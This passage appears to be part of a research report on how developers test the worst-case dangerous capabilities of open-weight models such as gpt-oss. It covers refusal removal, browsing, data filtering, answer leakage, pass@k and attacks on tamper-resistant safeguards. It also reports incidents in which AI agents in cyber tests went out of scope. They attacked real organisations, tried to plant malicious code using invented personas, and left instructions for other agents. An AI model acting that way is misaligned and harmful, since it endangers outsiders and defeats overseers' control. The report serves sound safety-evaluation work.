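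On the original Llama model, which had not been trained to forget anything, prompts did slightly better than tampering, with best scores of 75 and 71 per cent. Better prompts can raise a model's score even when training has not suppressed any of its knowledge, so evaluators should keep improving their prompts after removing the refusals.

### What removing refusals costs

The clearest measurements of damage come from a method that takes less compute than OpenAI's because it edits the model directly instead of training it. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) identified a pattern of internal activity that accompanies refusal and removed it from four models. It compared the models before and after the edit on GPQA, a mathematics competition and a set of hard reasoning puzzles. The edited model did worse in all but two comparisons, typically by 5 to 30 per cent of its original score. A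 model that had scored 60 per cent would drop to between 57 and 42 per cent. At the bottom of that range, the loss would completely hide the gain from removing a 30 per cent refusal rate.

The same work found signs that reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, use more than one internal pattern when deciding to refuse. Removing a single pattern may therefore leave some refusals in place while damaging the model's reasoning.

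Other changes to refusal behaviour have done less damage to a model's abilities, at least on some tests. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) studied ways of steering a model's internal activity, mainly as a defence, though the control versions sharply reduced refusals. None of the interventions much harmed general knowledge or school mathematics. Some lowered scores in coding and software tool use, although the size of the loss varied between training runs. An evaluator who checked only general knowledge would have missed these losses. This is a particular concern for a test like OpenAI's, where the altered model then uses a browser or a command line.

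*Refuse without Refusal* (2026) changed the examples that teach models to refuse, to make them turn down fewer harmless requests. Scores on six general tests hardly changed. This shows that developers can adjust refusals without much effect on unrelated abilities, but the models still refused harmful requests, so the result is weaker evidence about the effects of removing refusals altogether.

These results suggest that the performance lost by removing refusals depends heavily on the method. They are consistent with OpenAI's claim that careful reinforcement learning preserved GPQA performance, though none of them tested that kind of training. An evaluator who saves time by downloading one of the many altered versions other people have made therefore risks testing a model damaged by a crude method. That test would measure what a casual user can get for free, and the score could fall well short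 of what a skilled team would achieve.

### Checking the result

The basic check is to measure refusals before and after the training. The evaluator should do this on openly harmful requests, to see whether the training worked, and on the test questions, where refusals affect the score. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's plans, one of its high-urgency requests was for refusal rates before and after the training.

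A model with a refusal rate near zero may still withhold information by answering only part of a question. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful research. One group of models refused outright less than half the time but gave partial answers at a median rate of about 19 per cent. One of these models, DeepSeek R1, never refused outright but gave 85 partial answers. Roughly a third of the group's partial answers came with a sign that safety was the reason. The others may have had different causes, so a grader has to read an incomplete answer before deciding whether the model withheld information or lacked it.

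The evaluator also needs to measure general ability before and after removing refusals. *TamperBench* (2026), software for testing how well models resist tampering, tests for harmful compliance as well as general knowledge and reasoning. The ability tests should cover the skills the dangerous task requires, including tool use, and the released model must not refuse them. If it does, the "before" score will be too low, and the comparison may hide a loss of ability caused by the removal.

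Finally, the evaluator should sort failures on the dangerous-capability tests into refusals and genuine mistakes. METR also asked OpenAI to do this. OpenAI responded with results for a version of gpt-oss that had received only anti-refusal training. These results separate the effect of removing refusals from the effect of later training in biology or cybersecurity. OpenAI says it also separated refusals from other failures, and METR counted its request as met.

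Sorting the failures can reveal damage that doesn't show in the total score. In the earlier example of a 100-question test, the released model refuses 30 questions, gets 42 right and gets 28 wrong. After the removal it refuses none and gets 50 right. Suppose only 35 of those correct answers are among the 70 questions it was already willing to answer, down from 42. Refusals cannot explain that drop, because the model answered all 70 questions both times. With only 70 questions, a difference of seven could still be chance, so the evaluator should run the test several times before concluding that the training caused it.

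If the loss persists, the evaluator can try a gentler method or different training settings. Casper and colleagues note that the result of a tampering test can depend heavily on these settings, so one bad run does not show that removing refusals must reduce ability. OpenAI checked its settings with other researchers in the company and changed them where necessary. An evaluator who cannot recover the lost ability should report the size of the loss alongside the score, so that readers know the model could probably do better.

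## Adding web browsing and keeping the test valid

An attacker can easily connect a helpful-only model to the web, so a test that measures only what the model remembers will underestimate it. Wallace and colleagues also had practical evidence for this, because browsing had substantially raised the scores of earlier OpenAI models on biology risk tests. But with web access, the model may find the test answers online, and a model with few safeguards may interfere with computers that have nothing to do with the test.

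### Connecting a browser and learning to use it

Connecting a browsing tool doesn't change the model's weights. How much the tool helps depends on how well the model chooses search terms, recognises useful results and judges when it has read enough. Training improves these skills. OpenAI had trained gpt-oss to browse before releasing it, and Wallace and colleagues gave their altered version further browsing training.

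In the reinforcement learning runs for biology, the model wrote out some of its reasoning and then requested a search or a page. The software returned the contents, and the model reasoned about them before browsing again or answering. Because the training applies to the whole sequence, a high score for the answer also reinforces the searches that led to it, so nobody has to grade each search.

In early experiments, the model fell furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so Wallace and colleagues designed some of the practice material to improve this skill. They took procedures from the internet, used OpenAI's o3 model to insert errors, and trained gpt-oss to find them.

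### What browsing did to the scores

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool. They don't say how much each contributed, but refusals had lowered only the Gryphon score, so browsing probably produced most of any gain on the other three main biology tests. The specialist biology training therefore played a fairly small role, and an attacker without the expertise or data for it would still get much of the benefit.

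It is less clear how many attackers could get the gain from browsing. The attribution doesn't separate the effect of connecting the browsing tool from the effect of OpenAI's extra training in using it. If most of the gain came from connecting the tool, a hobbyist with a helpful-only gpt-oss could get that much in an afternoon. If it came mostly from the training, an attacker would also need strong reinforcement learning software. An evaluator can find out which by testing the helpful-only model with the browser connected, before any further training, and reporting that score separately.

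The altered model still did worse than human experts at finding errors in biology laboratory procedures, even with browsing and extra training data aimed at this skill.

Browsing made little difference in cybersecurity. Wallace and colleagues trained and tested gpt-oss on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find hidden text, the "flag". They then used another model to classify its attempts. Even after training, gpt-oss did not try to browse at all 74 per cent of the time, and browsing turned up something that helped it progress only 4 per cent of the time. If the 4 per cent refers to all attempts, browsing helped in about 15 per cent of the attempts that included it (4 out of 26). If it refers only to attempts with browsing, browsing helped in about 1 per cent of all attempts.

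Most of the model's failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling its tools and abandoning promising approaches too early. Looking up information online would not have fixed these problems. The training may also have discouraged browsing, since reinforcement learning strengthens a behavior only if it leads to solved puzzles.

Another reason not to apply the 4 per cent figure to real attacks is that the pages available to an attacker would be different. OpenAI had blocked the most helpful pages, the published solutions to the puzzles. An attacker facing a real company's network won't find a published solution either, but may find manuals for its software and reports of known flaws. Capture-the-flag challenges are a poor test of how useful those would be.

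### Looking up what the developer removed

Some developers remove dangerous material from the training text before pre-training, a practice known as data filtering. OpenAI filtered gpt-oss's pre-training data for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o. Anti-refusal training can't bring out knowledge that a model never acquired, but a model with a browser can look up the same material if it is on the web.

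In *Deep Ignorance*, the best-known test of filtering, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the full text and others on filtered versions. The researchers listed telltale terms from about 24,000 scientific documents related to biological threats, then flagged any training document that contained at least two of these terms. The stricter filter removed every flagged document, about 8 per cent of the pre-training collection. A milder version passed some flagged documents to a small classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1 per cent as much computing as training.

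The filtered models scored no better than chance on a biology test that kept them from comparing the answer options, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after pre-training. Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles restored none of the biology knowledge, but it quickly undid one of those added safeguards.

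O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, and a later estimate puts the computing cost of one such attack at about $50. They expect getting the text to be the bigger obstacle. The public dataset they used and its test questions cost over $200,000 to make, and an attacker might have to spend tens of thousands of dollars to collect something comparable.

Browsing gets round this obstacle because the model needs to read only the passage that bears on the question. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 abstracts of biology papers and had another AI model write a multiple-choice question about each, meant to be hard for a non-expert who hadn't seen the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models performed well when given the abstract. A second defence, circuit breaking, trains a model so that its internal processing of a dangerous topic becomes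 scrambled. It worked better, since models trained this way often failed even when given the abstract. But when O'Brien and colleagues both fine-tuned the models and gave them the abstract, every defence they tried failed.

This experiment shows that a model can use a passage in place of memorized knowledge. It doesn't show how often a model would find the right passage, because the researchers supplied it. It also doesn't show that the model could carry out a harmful project, which would require combining many sources and noticing what is missing from all of them. O'Brien and colleagues also argue that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could search for it directly, so the model adds little. That argument is fair for single facts but weaker for novices, who may not know what to search for or which of twenty papers to believe.

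Other results on filtering are mixed. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), reports that filtering reduced a model's accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent, measured relative to random guessing. OpenAI took the milder step of halving some biology datasets and saw no difference when it compared gpt-oss with o4-mini. Casper and colleagues suspect the details of the filter matter a lot, and think removing a whole field of science works better than removing a niche topic.

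*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, October 2026) suggests that filtering is weakest where the removed data is easy to get. The paper covers models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins instead of from text. Biologists use such models to predict, for example, how a mutation will change a protein. The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. They trained some on all the proteins in a public database and others on the same database without viral proteins.

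The filter worked better on larger models. Maiwald and colleagues measured the correlation between the models' predictions about mutations and laboratory measurements, where 1 means perfect agreement. For viral proteins, the correlation rose by 0.196 from the smallest to the largest unfiltered model, but by only 0.071 for the filtered models. For all other proteins, the two improved by almost the same amount.

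Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance. Even the largest model needed no more than 24 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations), or 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor, at a cost of less than $80. Pre-training that model took about 5,700 exaFLOPs, using the rule of thumb of six calculations per weight per token, so undoing the filter took less than half a per cent as much computation. The cost rose with the size of the model, and Maiwald and colleagues think it could become an obstacle for much larger ones. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that the cost of collecting dangerous text could hinder this kind of fine-tuning, but most of the relevant protein sequences are already public. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* also reports that fine-tuning can quickly recover excluded knowledge in some cases.

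Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and studied a single design. They also didn't test retrieval. Some protein models can look up related sequences while they work, and the team expects filtering to be less effective against those. Their scores measure skill with viral proteins and don't directly measure the ability to cause harm.

Evaluators should therefore give a filtered model a browser. Without one, the test may overstate the filter's protection, because a web search may undo it.

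### When the test's answers are online

The same browser can also make the test invalid. People who enter hacking competitions publish their solutions, and scientists publish the procedures that biology questions are based on. If a model finds the solution to a test question, its score no longer measures the ability the evaluator cares about, because a real attacker would have no published solution to look up.

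Suppose a model can solve 40 per cent of the questions by itself and can find published answers to 20 per cent, spread evenly over easy and hard ones. It can then copy answers to a fifth of the 60 per cent it couldn't solve, which raises its score by 12 points to 52 per cent. Leaked answers therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is, which is the opposite of the effect of missed refusals.

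Leaked answers do more damage during training than during testing. Reinforcement learning would reward the model for finding a solution page, so the model might learn to search for answers instead of learning to hack. Wallace and colleagues trained the model with web access on 264 public challenges, so they had to guard against leaks in training as well as in testing.

Their main precaution was to block websites. They used o3 with a browser to list every domain that held a solution or the source code for one of the challenges, repeated the search several times, then blocked those domains. For one of the biology tests they also blocked certain sources, including a site where scientists share laboratory procedures. Such a list can miss copies on forums, in other languages or on pages published later. Blocking a large code-sharing site to hide one solution also removes software and documentation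 that any real attacker would use. Blocking is more of a problem in the biology test, because a novice whose experiment has failed might well look up the published procedure. With that procedure blocked, the test measures whether the model can reason its way to the error, but it underestimates how much help a user with the whole web would get.

Wallace and colleagues added a second filter that blocked any page containing a challenge's name or flag, which catches copies on sites nobody had listed. They exempted a few challenges from the name rule because their names were common cybersecurity terms, and blocking every page with those words would have cut off much of the useful web. The filter can also miss solutions that appear in a video or screenshot, or that don't include the challenge's name. It suits capture-the-flag puzzles because each has a unique flag, whereas the answer to a biology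 question is usually an explanation that can be worded in many ways.

After these precautions, Wallace and colleagues saw no case of the model cheating with its browser, but solutions could still have leaked through its memory. The challenges came from public competitions, and if a solution was in the pre-training text, the model could recall it without opening a page, which a blocklist can't prevent.

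Evaluators can also check for cheating after the test. A classifier, usually another language model, reads the record of each attempt and flags those in which the answer seems to have been copied from a web page. It may miss a model that reads a solution and then writes out a plausible derivation. It may also flag legitimate research, since the browser is there to help the model find papers with relevant facts. Evaluators therefore have to define the difference between research and copying, which is hard to do for biology questions.

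People can judge such borderline cases better, but they read slowly, and a small sample can easily miss rare cheating. If a model copies an answer in one attempt in a hundred, a reviewer who reads 50 random attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of seeing no cheating. The reviewer would have to read about 300 to bring that below 5 per cent. It makes sense for people to check everything the classifier flags, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate what it misses.

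The most thorough remedy is to write questions whose answers have never been online. OpenAI did this for a test called TroubleshootingBench. Biologists with doctorates wrote down procedures they had used themselves and that were not available online. If a procedure was based on a publication, they had to change several steps substantially. They then introduced errors and wrote questions asking what had gone wrong. OpenAI received more than a hundred procedures and kept 52.

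Such questions are expensive, so there are few of them. OpenAI scored models on one question for each procedure. With 52 questions and a score near 50 per cent, the uncertainty from chance alone is about 14 points either way. The secrecy also depends on the biologists knowing what is online, and it is lost if the questions leak. A paper may also describe a procedure similar to a "new" one, though a model that found it and worked out the difference should arguably get the point.

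Unpublished questions are designed to ask about things the web doesn't cover well, so they favour reasoning over search. But much of what a real attacker needs may be in published papers. A sensible test would include both unpublished questions and questions that published papers can answer, and report the scores separately. It would also report which models had a browser, since unequal access can distort comparisons.

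### Keeping the model away from real systems

Evaluators who tested models with web access used to worry mainly about leaked answers. In July 2026 it became clear that the models themselves could do damage. OpenAI's agents (models that use tools to work through a task over many steps) had broken into Hugging Face during a test, and two more organisations found unauthorised attacks in their own records.

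AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI was comparing two simulated networks by having agents try to solve a hacking challenge on them. It had switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity, and it had deliberately left internet access on so that the agents could download tools and work under conditions like a human attacker's. AISI counted 19 actions against real people or organisations outside the test, spread across 10 of the runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

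Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These counts are poor estimates of how often either model would do this, because a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. The runs also weren't independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. This is also a form of answer leakage, and a blocklist drawn up in advance wouldn't cover it because the agents wrote the pages during the test.

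AISI gives several reasons for the behaviour. The task was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't be solved within the rules. But agents also went beyond the intended scope in runs where they had all the instructions they needed. Nobody had told them to leave real people alone, because that had not seemed necessary with earlier models. AISI was not monitoring the agents themselves as they worked, but its general security monitoring detected the unusual traffic, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour.

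A follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), recreated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models behaved similarly. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model to recognise where the test ends, or on its written reasoning to explain why it went past that point.

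In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during capture-the-flag tests on networks that were supposed to be closed. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and the earliest case dated from April, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. The models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic found the cases only when it went through its records after the OpenAI incident, so the first had gone unnoticed for about three months.

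Anthropic's models had run without the usual filters and monitoring, but they still had their safety training. Malicious fine-tuning removes the refusals as well and may then train the model to hack, so an evaluator has no reason to expect the resulting model to show more restraint. Gpt-oss was probably too weak for this to matter much in 2025, since it couldn't complete any of OpenAI's simulated network attacks without hints. A more capable open-weight model could endanger outsiders while its developer is still testing it to decide whether to release it.

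Both organisations changed their practices. Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it found signs that Claude had reached the internet. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), it later also paused training and tightened its security procedures. AISI is adding detailed network controls to its simulated networks, and its staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of granting it by default. It is also introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run, and checking beforehand that every task can be solved within the rules.

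How much web access a test needs depends on the field. For biology questions, a model mostly has to read, so the evaluator can give it a tool that only fetches pages. This tool can't create accounts or run programs on other machines, although even a page request sends some information out. Hacking tests need a command line, which is far riskier with an open internet connection. For these tests, the evaluator can install the necessary software inside the closed network beforehand and allow access to only a short list of outside sites. These limits reduce the danger to outsiders and the chance that the model finds a published solution, but the test may then underestimate what an attacker with the whole web could do.

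## Testing whether more effort would raise the score

A simulated attack can be weaker than a real one because the evaluators restricted the browser or stopped too early. A developer who calls a score the worst case is claiming that an attacker who worked harder would not do much better. Evaluators can test this claim by working harder themselves and checking whether the score rises.

This check comes from older research on attacks against machine-learning systems. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) repeats a rule from Carlini and colleagues that researchers should plot an attack's success against the number of steps the attacker takes and confirm that doubling the steps does not raise it. Hardly any realistic attacker can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

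An evaluator of a language model can add training data, train for longer, allow more or longer attempts at each task, or improve the scaffold. The score may stop rising with one of these changes but still rise with another.

### More data and more votes in biology

In biology, Wallace and colleagues put most of their extra effort into data, including expert material and the synthetic exercises in finding laboratory errors. The exercises did not make the model as good as the human experts at finding such errors, though a much larger set might have helped more.

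They also used the highest of gpt-oss's three reasoning settings, which control how much the model writes before it answers, so the altered model's scores already include any gain from a higher setting. OpenAI reports that the released gpt-oss-120b got 67.1 per cent of GPQA questions right on the lowest setting, 73.1 on the middle one and 80.1 on the highest.

Wallace and colleagues also tried majority voting on multiple-choice questions. Several copies of the model answered each question independently, and the most common answer counted. Adding more copies did not improve the score.

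This result doesn't show that the extra answers contained nothing useful, because voting helps only where the right answer is already the model's most common one. Suppose the model answers one question correctly 60 per cent of the time, and on another gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. Its average score is 50 per cent. With many votes, it gets the first question right almost always and the second almost never, so its score is still about 50 per cent. But it often produced the right answer to both questions, and someone who could recognise a right answer would score nearly 100 per cent. In biology, checking an answer usually means running an experiment, so voting is a reasonable imitation of an attacker who can't do that.

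### The comparison with o4-mini

An attacker could also continue pre-training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had cut. Wallace and colleagues did not try this. They relied instead on the comparison with o4-mini, which did no better on biology although OpenAI had not halved its biology data. The two models are close in general ability, so a large deficit in biology would have been visible in this comparison. OpenAI reports 80.1 per cent for gpt-oss-120b and 81.4 per cent for o4-mini on GPQA, and 97.9 and 99.5 per cent on a mathematics competition in which both could use tools.

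Even so, this is weak evidence that more pre-training on biology would bring no quick gains. It concerns only the value of the second half of the data, and other differences between the models may hide a deficit. Both models could browse when OpenAI ran its long-form biology questions. If they could also browse in this comparison, gpt-oss may have made up for a deficit by looking up what it had not learned.

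The paper doesn't settle whether more effort would raise the scores. Its list of things that might still raise them includes further pre-training on the documents that OpenAI's filters had removed.

### Capture-the-flag challenges and simulated networks

For cybersecurity, OpenAI took capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions and sorted most of them by difficulty into high school, collegiate and professional levels. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 challenges from the high school, collegiate and unsorted groups, covering fields including cryptography, web applications and the analysis of compiled programs. The researchers used Cybench, a separate public set, to decide when to stop training, and kept the professional challenges for the final test. The model worked in an isolated system with a command line and standard security software.

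OpenAI also tested the model on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty. A challenge usually involves one program or machine, while a network requires the model to plan an operation and carry out several steps that depend on each other. In the medium-difficulty network, the model had to combine several weaknesses in an online shop and move between machines. OpenAI ran each network in three ways: with little more than a goal, with a rough plan as a hint, and with part of the solution already written.

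Training made little difference. On the professional challenges, the altered model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored three percentage points lower than OpenAI's o3. On the networks, every model, including o3, scored zero without hints. OpenAI's model card reports that no model solved a network even with hints, but its paper implies that some did.

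Wallace and colleagues then tried training gpt-oss to imitate an internal forerunner of o3. The forerunner attempted the high school and unsorted challenges, and the team trained gpt-oss on the records of its successes. Because a model may learn poorly from text unlike its own, they also tried having gpt-oss reword the records first. Neither version helped. They also changed the scaffold so that the model proposed several possible next actions at each step and then chose among them, which brought only small gains. They report that no additional method added more than four percentage points or would have brought gpt-oss up to o3.

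Four points would be enough to close a gap of three, so the two figures presumably refer to different versions of the model or different numbers of attempts. Neither figure is very informative, because the confidence intervals on some tests are several points wide.

Wallace and colleagues attribute the weak results mainly to the model's limited general skill at long tasks. Besides its trouble with time and tools, the model guessed at flags when it should have kept working, and it underused hints on the networks. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in such skills, and training on 264 more puzzles was unlikely to improve them much.

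Scores have since risen as models' general skill has improved. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute on ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026. Later models solved more of the Institute's 71 capture-the-flag challenges and did so more reliably, with the largest gains on the hard ones. A version of Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the Institute's simulated networks from start to finish.

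The Institute's networks differ from OpenAI's, and all ten models are closed, so these results don't show that anyone could get better performance from gpt-oss. But they show how quickly OpenAI's finding can go out of date. In August 2025, OpenAI could treat complete network attacks as beyond every model it had tested. A developer releasing weights in 2026 would have to test that again, and might find it was no longer true.

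### Counting repeated attempts

A hacker who fails can often try again. OpenAI therefore reported pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. It ran each capture-the-flag challenge 16 times and reported pass@12.

The usual way to estimate pass@k is to run the task n times, count the c successes, and ask how often k runs drawn at random from the n would include a success:

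pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n, and the fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 16 runs, one success and k = 12, there are 1,820 ways to choose 12 runs, and 455 of them leave out the successful run. The estimate is 1 − 455/1,820, or 0.75, which matches the 12 in 16 chance that the successful run is among those chosen.

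| Successes in 16 runs | Success rate per attempt | pass@12 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 6.25% | 75% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 95% |
| 3 | 18.75% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 25% | 99.9% |

The measure favours the model, which suits a worst-case test. One success in 16 runs, even by luck, counts as three-quarters of a solved challenge. The measure is also noisy for hard challenges. If the model's true success rate on a challenge is one in sixteen, there is about a 36 per cent chance that all 16 runs fail and the challenge counts as zero.

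The same caution applies to the networks, for which OpenAI ran 30 trials. If it ran 30 on each network, failing all 30 is still compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a success rate of nearly 10 per cent on that network. It is less plausible that the model had such a rate on all five networks and failed every time by chance.

### How many attempts an attacker can afford

Wallace and colleagues also asked how many attempts gpt-oss would need to reach 75 per cent on the professional challenges, and estimated 367. They fitted this curve to their results:

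pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

In this formula, p is the success rate of a single attempt, and α describes how much retrying helps. If α is 1, attempts are independent. If α is lower, attempts tend to fail in the same way, so each new one helps less.

The estimate of 367 attempts is high mainly because of α. Suppose, for illustration, that p is 20 per cent. If attempts were independent, the model would need seven to pass 75 per cent. It would need 39 with α at 0.5, and about 360 with α at 0.31, which is close to the published estimate. When α is this low, a small error in it changes the result a lot. The model would need about 215 attempts at 0.34 and about 680 at 0.28. If the team fitted the curve to 16 runs per challenge, it also extended the curve to 23 times as many attempts as it had observed. The true figure could easily be half or twice the estimate.

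The formula also assumes that the model can solve every challenge given enough attempts. If some professional challenges are beyond it, the curve levels off below 100 per cent, and perhaps no number of attempts would reach 75 per cent. A caption in the paper gives the target as 50 per cent, while the text gives 75. Under this formula, reaching 50 per cent takes at most half as many attempts as reaching 75, and only about 40 attempts with the illustrative values above.

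Whether needing 367 attempts would stop an attacker depends on the consequences of each failure. Wallace and colleagues think a well-resourced attacker could make that many attempts when searching open-source code for flaws, since the attacker can do that work on their own machines. At a dollar each, the attempts would cost $367. An attacker who doesn't care which program is vulnerable can also try many programs instead of retrying the same one, which avoids some of the repeated failure that α measures.

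When the target is a live system, its defenders may notice the attack. If each attempt carried a 1 per cent risk of detection, an attacker would have only about a 2.5 per cent chance of making 367 attempts undetected. Wallace and colleagues expect that number of attempts to deter such attackers.

The attacker must also be able to recognise a success. In cybersecurity, an attacker can run an exploit to see whether it works, so pass@k can describe what an attacker could really do. For most biology questions, pass@k would be too generous, because someone with 367 different answers and no way to check them is not much better off than someone with one.

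### Whether a flat curve shows a ceiling

If several kinds of extra effort all fail to raise a score, the simplest explanation is that the model can't do much better. This is a reasonable reading of the gpt-oss results, especially because the team tried methods that work in different ways, but a score can also stay flat for other reasons.

When a test is very hard, an all-or-nothing score like OpenAI's can miss progress. A model that goes from failing at the first step of a network attack to failing at the last still scores zero. The Institute avoids this on one of its networks, The Last Ones, by counting how many of 32 milestones a model reaches. McFadyen and colleagues gave five models up to 100 million tokens for each attempt. By then, progress had levelled off for two of them, the oldest and the newest. The oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seems to have reached the limit of its ability, while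 the newest, Mythos Preview, had already reached most of the milestones.

Extra effort may also fail to raise the score because it is the wrong kind. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, McFadyen and colleagues raised the allowance from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained only 0.3 points. Anyone who stopped there would have reported that the models could do no better. But when the researchers counted each answer as a pass or a fail and let the models submit repeatedly, the pass rate rose by 14 points between the first submission and the best. Splitting the tokens among ten separate runs and counting the best one raised the pass rate from 50 to 78 per cent.

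On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks that resemble hacking more closely, ten separate runs beat one long run only when the total allowance reached 5 to 10 million tokens. Below that, each run was too short to get far. An evaluator therefore needs to vary both the number of attempts and their length, even when also choosing among candidate actions, as OpenAI did.

The length of an attempt seems to matter particularly in cybersecurity. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 50 million tokens for each capture-the-flag attempt, and all ten models were still improving at that limit. One of them was o3, the model OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with in cybersecurity. Their definition of "still improving" is lenient, though, since it requires a gain of only one point for every tenfold increase in tokens. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) also found that success on Cybench rises with spending and tokens,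 though unevenly. In a test of defensive security work, its more expensive runs did not reliably do better.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was small and their scaffolds were basic. The data covered cryptography puzzles well but had no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. Other researchers had already improved results with scaffolds that track progress and hand parts of a task to helper agents. The paper also names specialised security software, combinations of several models, and a separate model to judge the answers as possible improvements. It reports the effect of training on all 264 challenges, but training on 66 and 132 as well would have given a better estimate of the effect of training on 528.

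OpenAI's model card describes the cybersecurity scores as probable lower bounds, because better scaffolding or elicitation could raise them substantially. That is hard to reconcile with calling the exercise a worst-case estimate. The results support a narrower claim, that OpenAI had gained nearly all it could from the methods it tried, at the scale it tried them.

### Sensitivity to settings

A method can also fail because the evaluator used the wrong settings or ran it only once. The best evidence on this comes from tests of safeguards designed to survive fine-tuning. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) re-examined two of them. The developers of the first had reported that a protected model still refused more than 90 per cent of harmful questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 examples of harmful answers. The developers of the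 second had tested it against 28 attacks, most of them variations on fine-tuning.

Qi and colleagues repeated the original attack on the first safeguard five times with the same model, data and code, except that they shuffled the training examples at random. With two of the original training settings, the most successful run made the protected model almost as harmful as an unprotected one. The published result fell within the range of outcomes, so the safeguard's creators had reported it correctly, but their attack had not shuffled the examples. Different training software, small changes to the attack and even a different format for the test questions could also reverse the conclusion about whether the safeguard worked.

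Later work has extended this to attackers who simply continue the same attack for longer. Zloczower and colleagues applied six safeguards to four open-weight models and attacked each combination at three intensities, making 72 runs. Within each run, they varied only the length of the attack. In every run the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model, under the most intense attack, all six safeguards finished within 0.013 of the score with no protection. However, one safeguard held on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's general ability. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) found that attacks requiring no fine-tuning could also defeat such safeguards.

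These experiments measure how well safeguards last, whereas OpenAI had removed the safeguards and was measuring skill. Bringing back a behaviour that training has suppressed is probably easier than creating an ability the model never had, so OpenAI's results may not be as sensitive as those in the safeguard studies. Even so, a report that extra training did not help still describes a failed attack, and the safeguard studies show how often a failed attack succeeds on another try. OpenAI reduced the risk of missing a successful attack by having other researchers in the company check its training settings. Repeating the most promising runs with different random orders would reduce that risk further and show how much of a three-point difference is luck.

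### Gains that arrive after release

Attackers also have more time than evaluators. The weights of gpt-oss have stayed the same since August 2025, but the methods for using them have changed. McFadyen and colleagues relied on three simple techniques: larger token allowances, automatic summaries that let a model continue after its working memory fills up, and repeated submissions. None requires retraining, so anyone with gpt-oss and enough computing power can apply them. Newer models can also write better training examples than the forerunner of o3 could in 2025, though OpenAI's failed attempt at imitation suggests this may not help much.

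How much an older model would gain is uncertain. McFadyen and colleagues found that later models generally make better use of a large allowance, and Sonnet 4.5, released about eight weeks after gpt-oss, levelled off on The Last Ones within the tested range. Some of the progress since 2025 therefore comes from the new models themselves, and a better scaffold can't reproduce it in an older one.

A developer can measure the rest by repeating the attack on its own released model a year later, with the scaffolds and token budgets then in use. It could not withdraw the weights if the score were much higher, but it would learn how far its original test had fallen short and could allow for a similar gain when deciding on the next release.

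## Comparing the altered model with other models and with experts

An altered model's score of 28 per cent on a test of laboratory skill could be reassuring or alarming, depending on how well biologists and models already available for download do on the same questions. Wallace and colleagues therefore compared the altered gpt-oss-120b with human experts, with OpenAI's closed model o3, and with three open-weight models from other developers. Most of the comparisons are in biology, because the alterations made little difference in cybersecurity.

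### What the biology tests measure

OpenAI ran four main tests itself and four more with SecureBio, a non-profit that studies risks from biotechnology. A dash in the table means OpenAI gives no figure.

| Test | What it measures | Source | Questions | Expert baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
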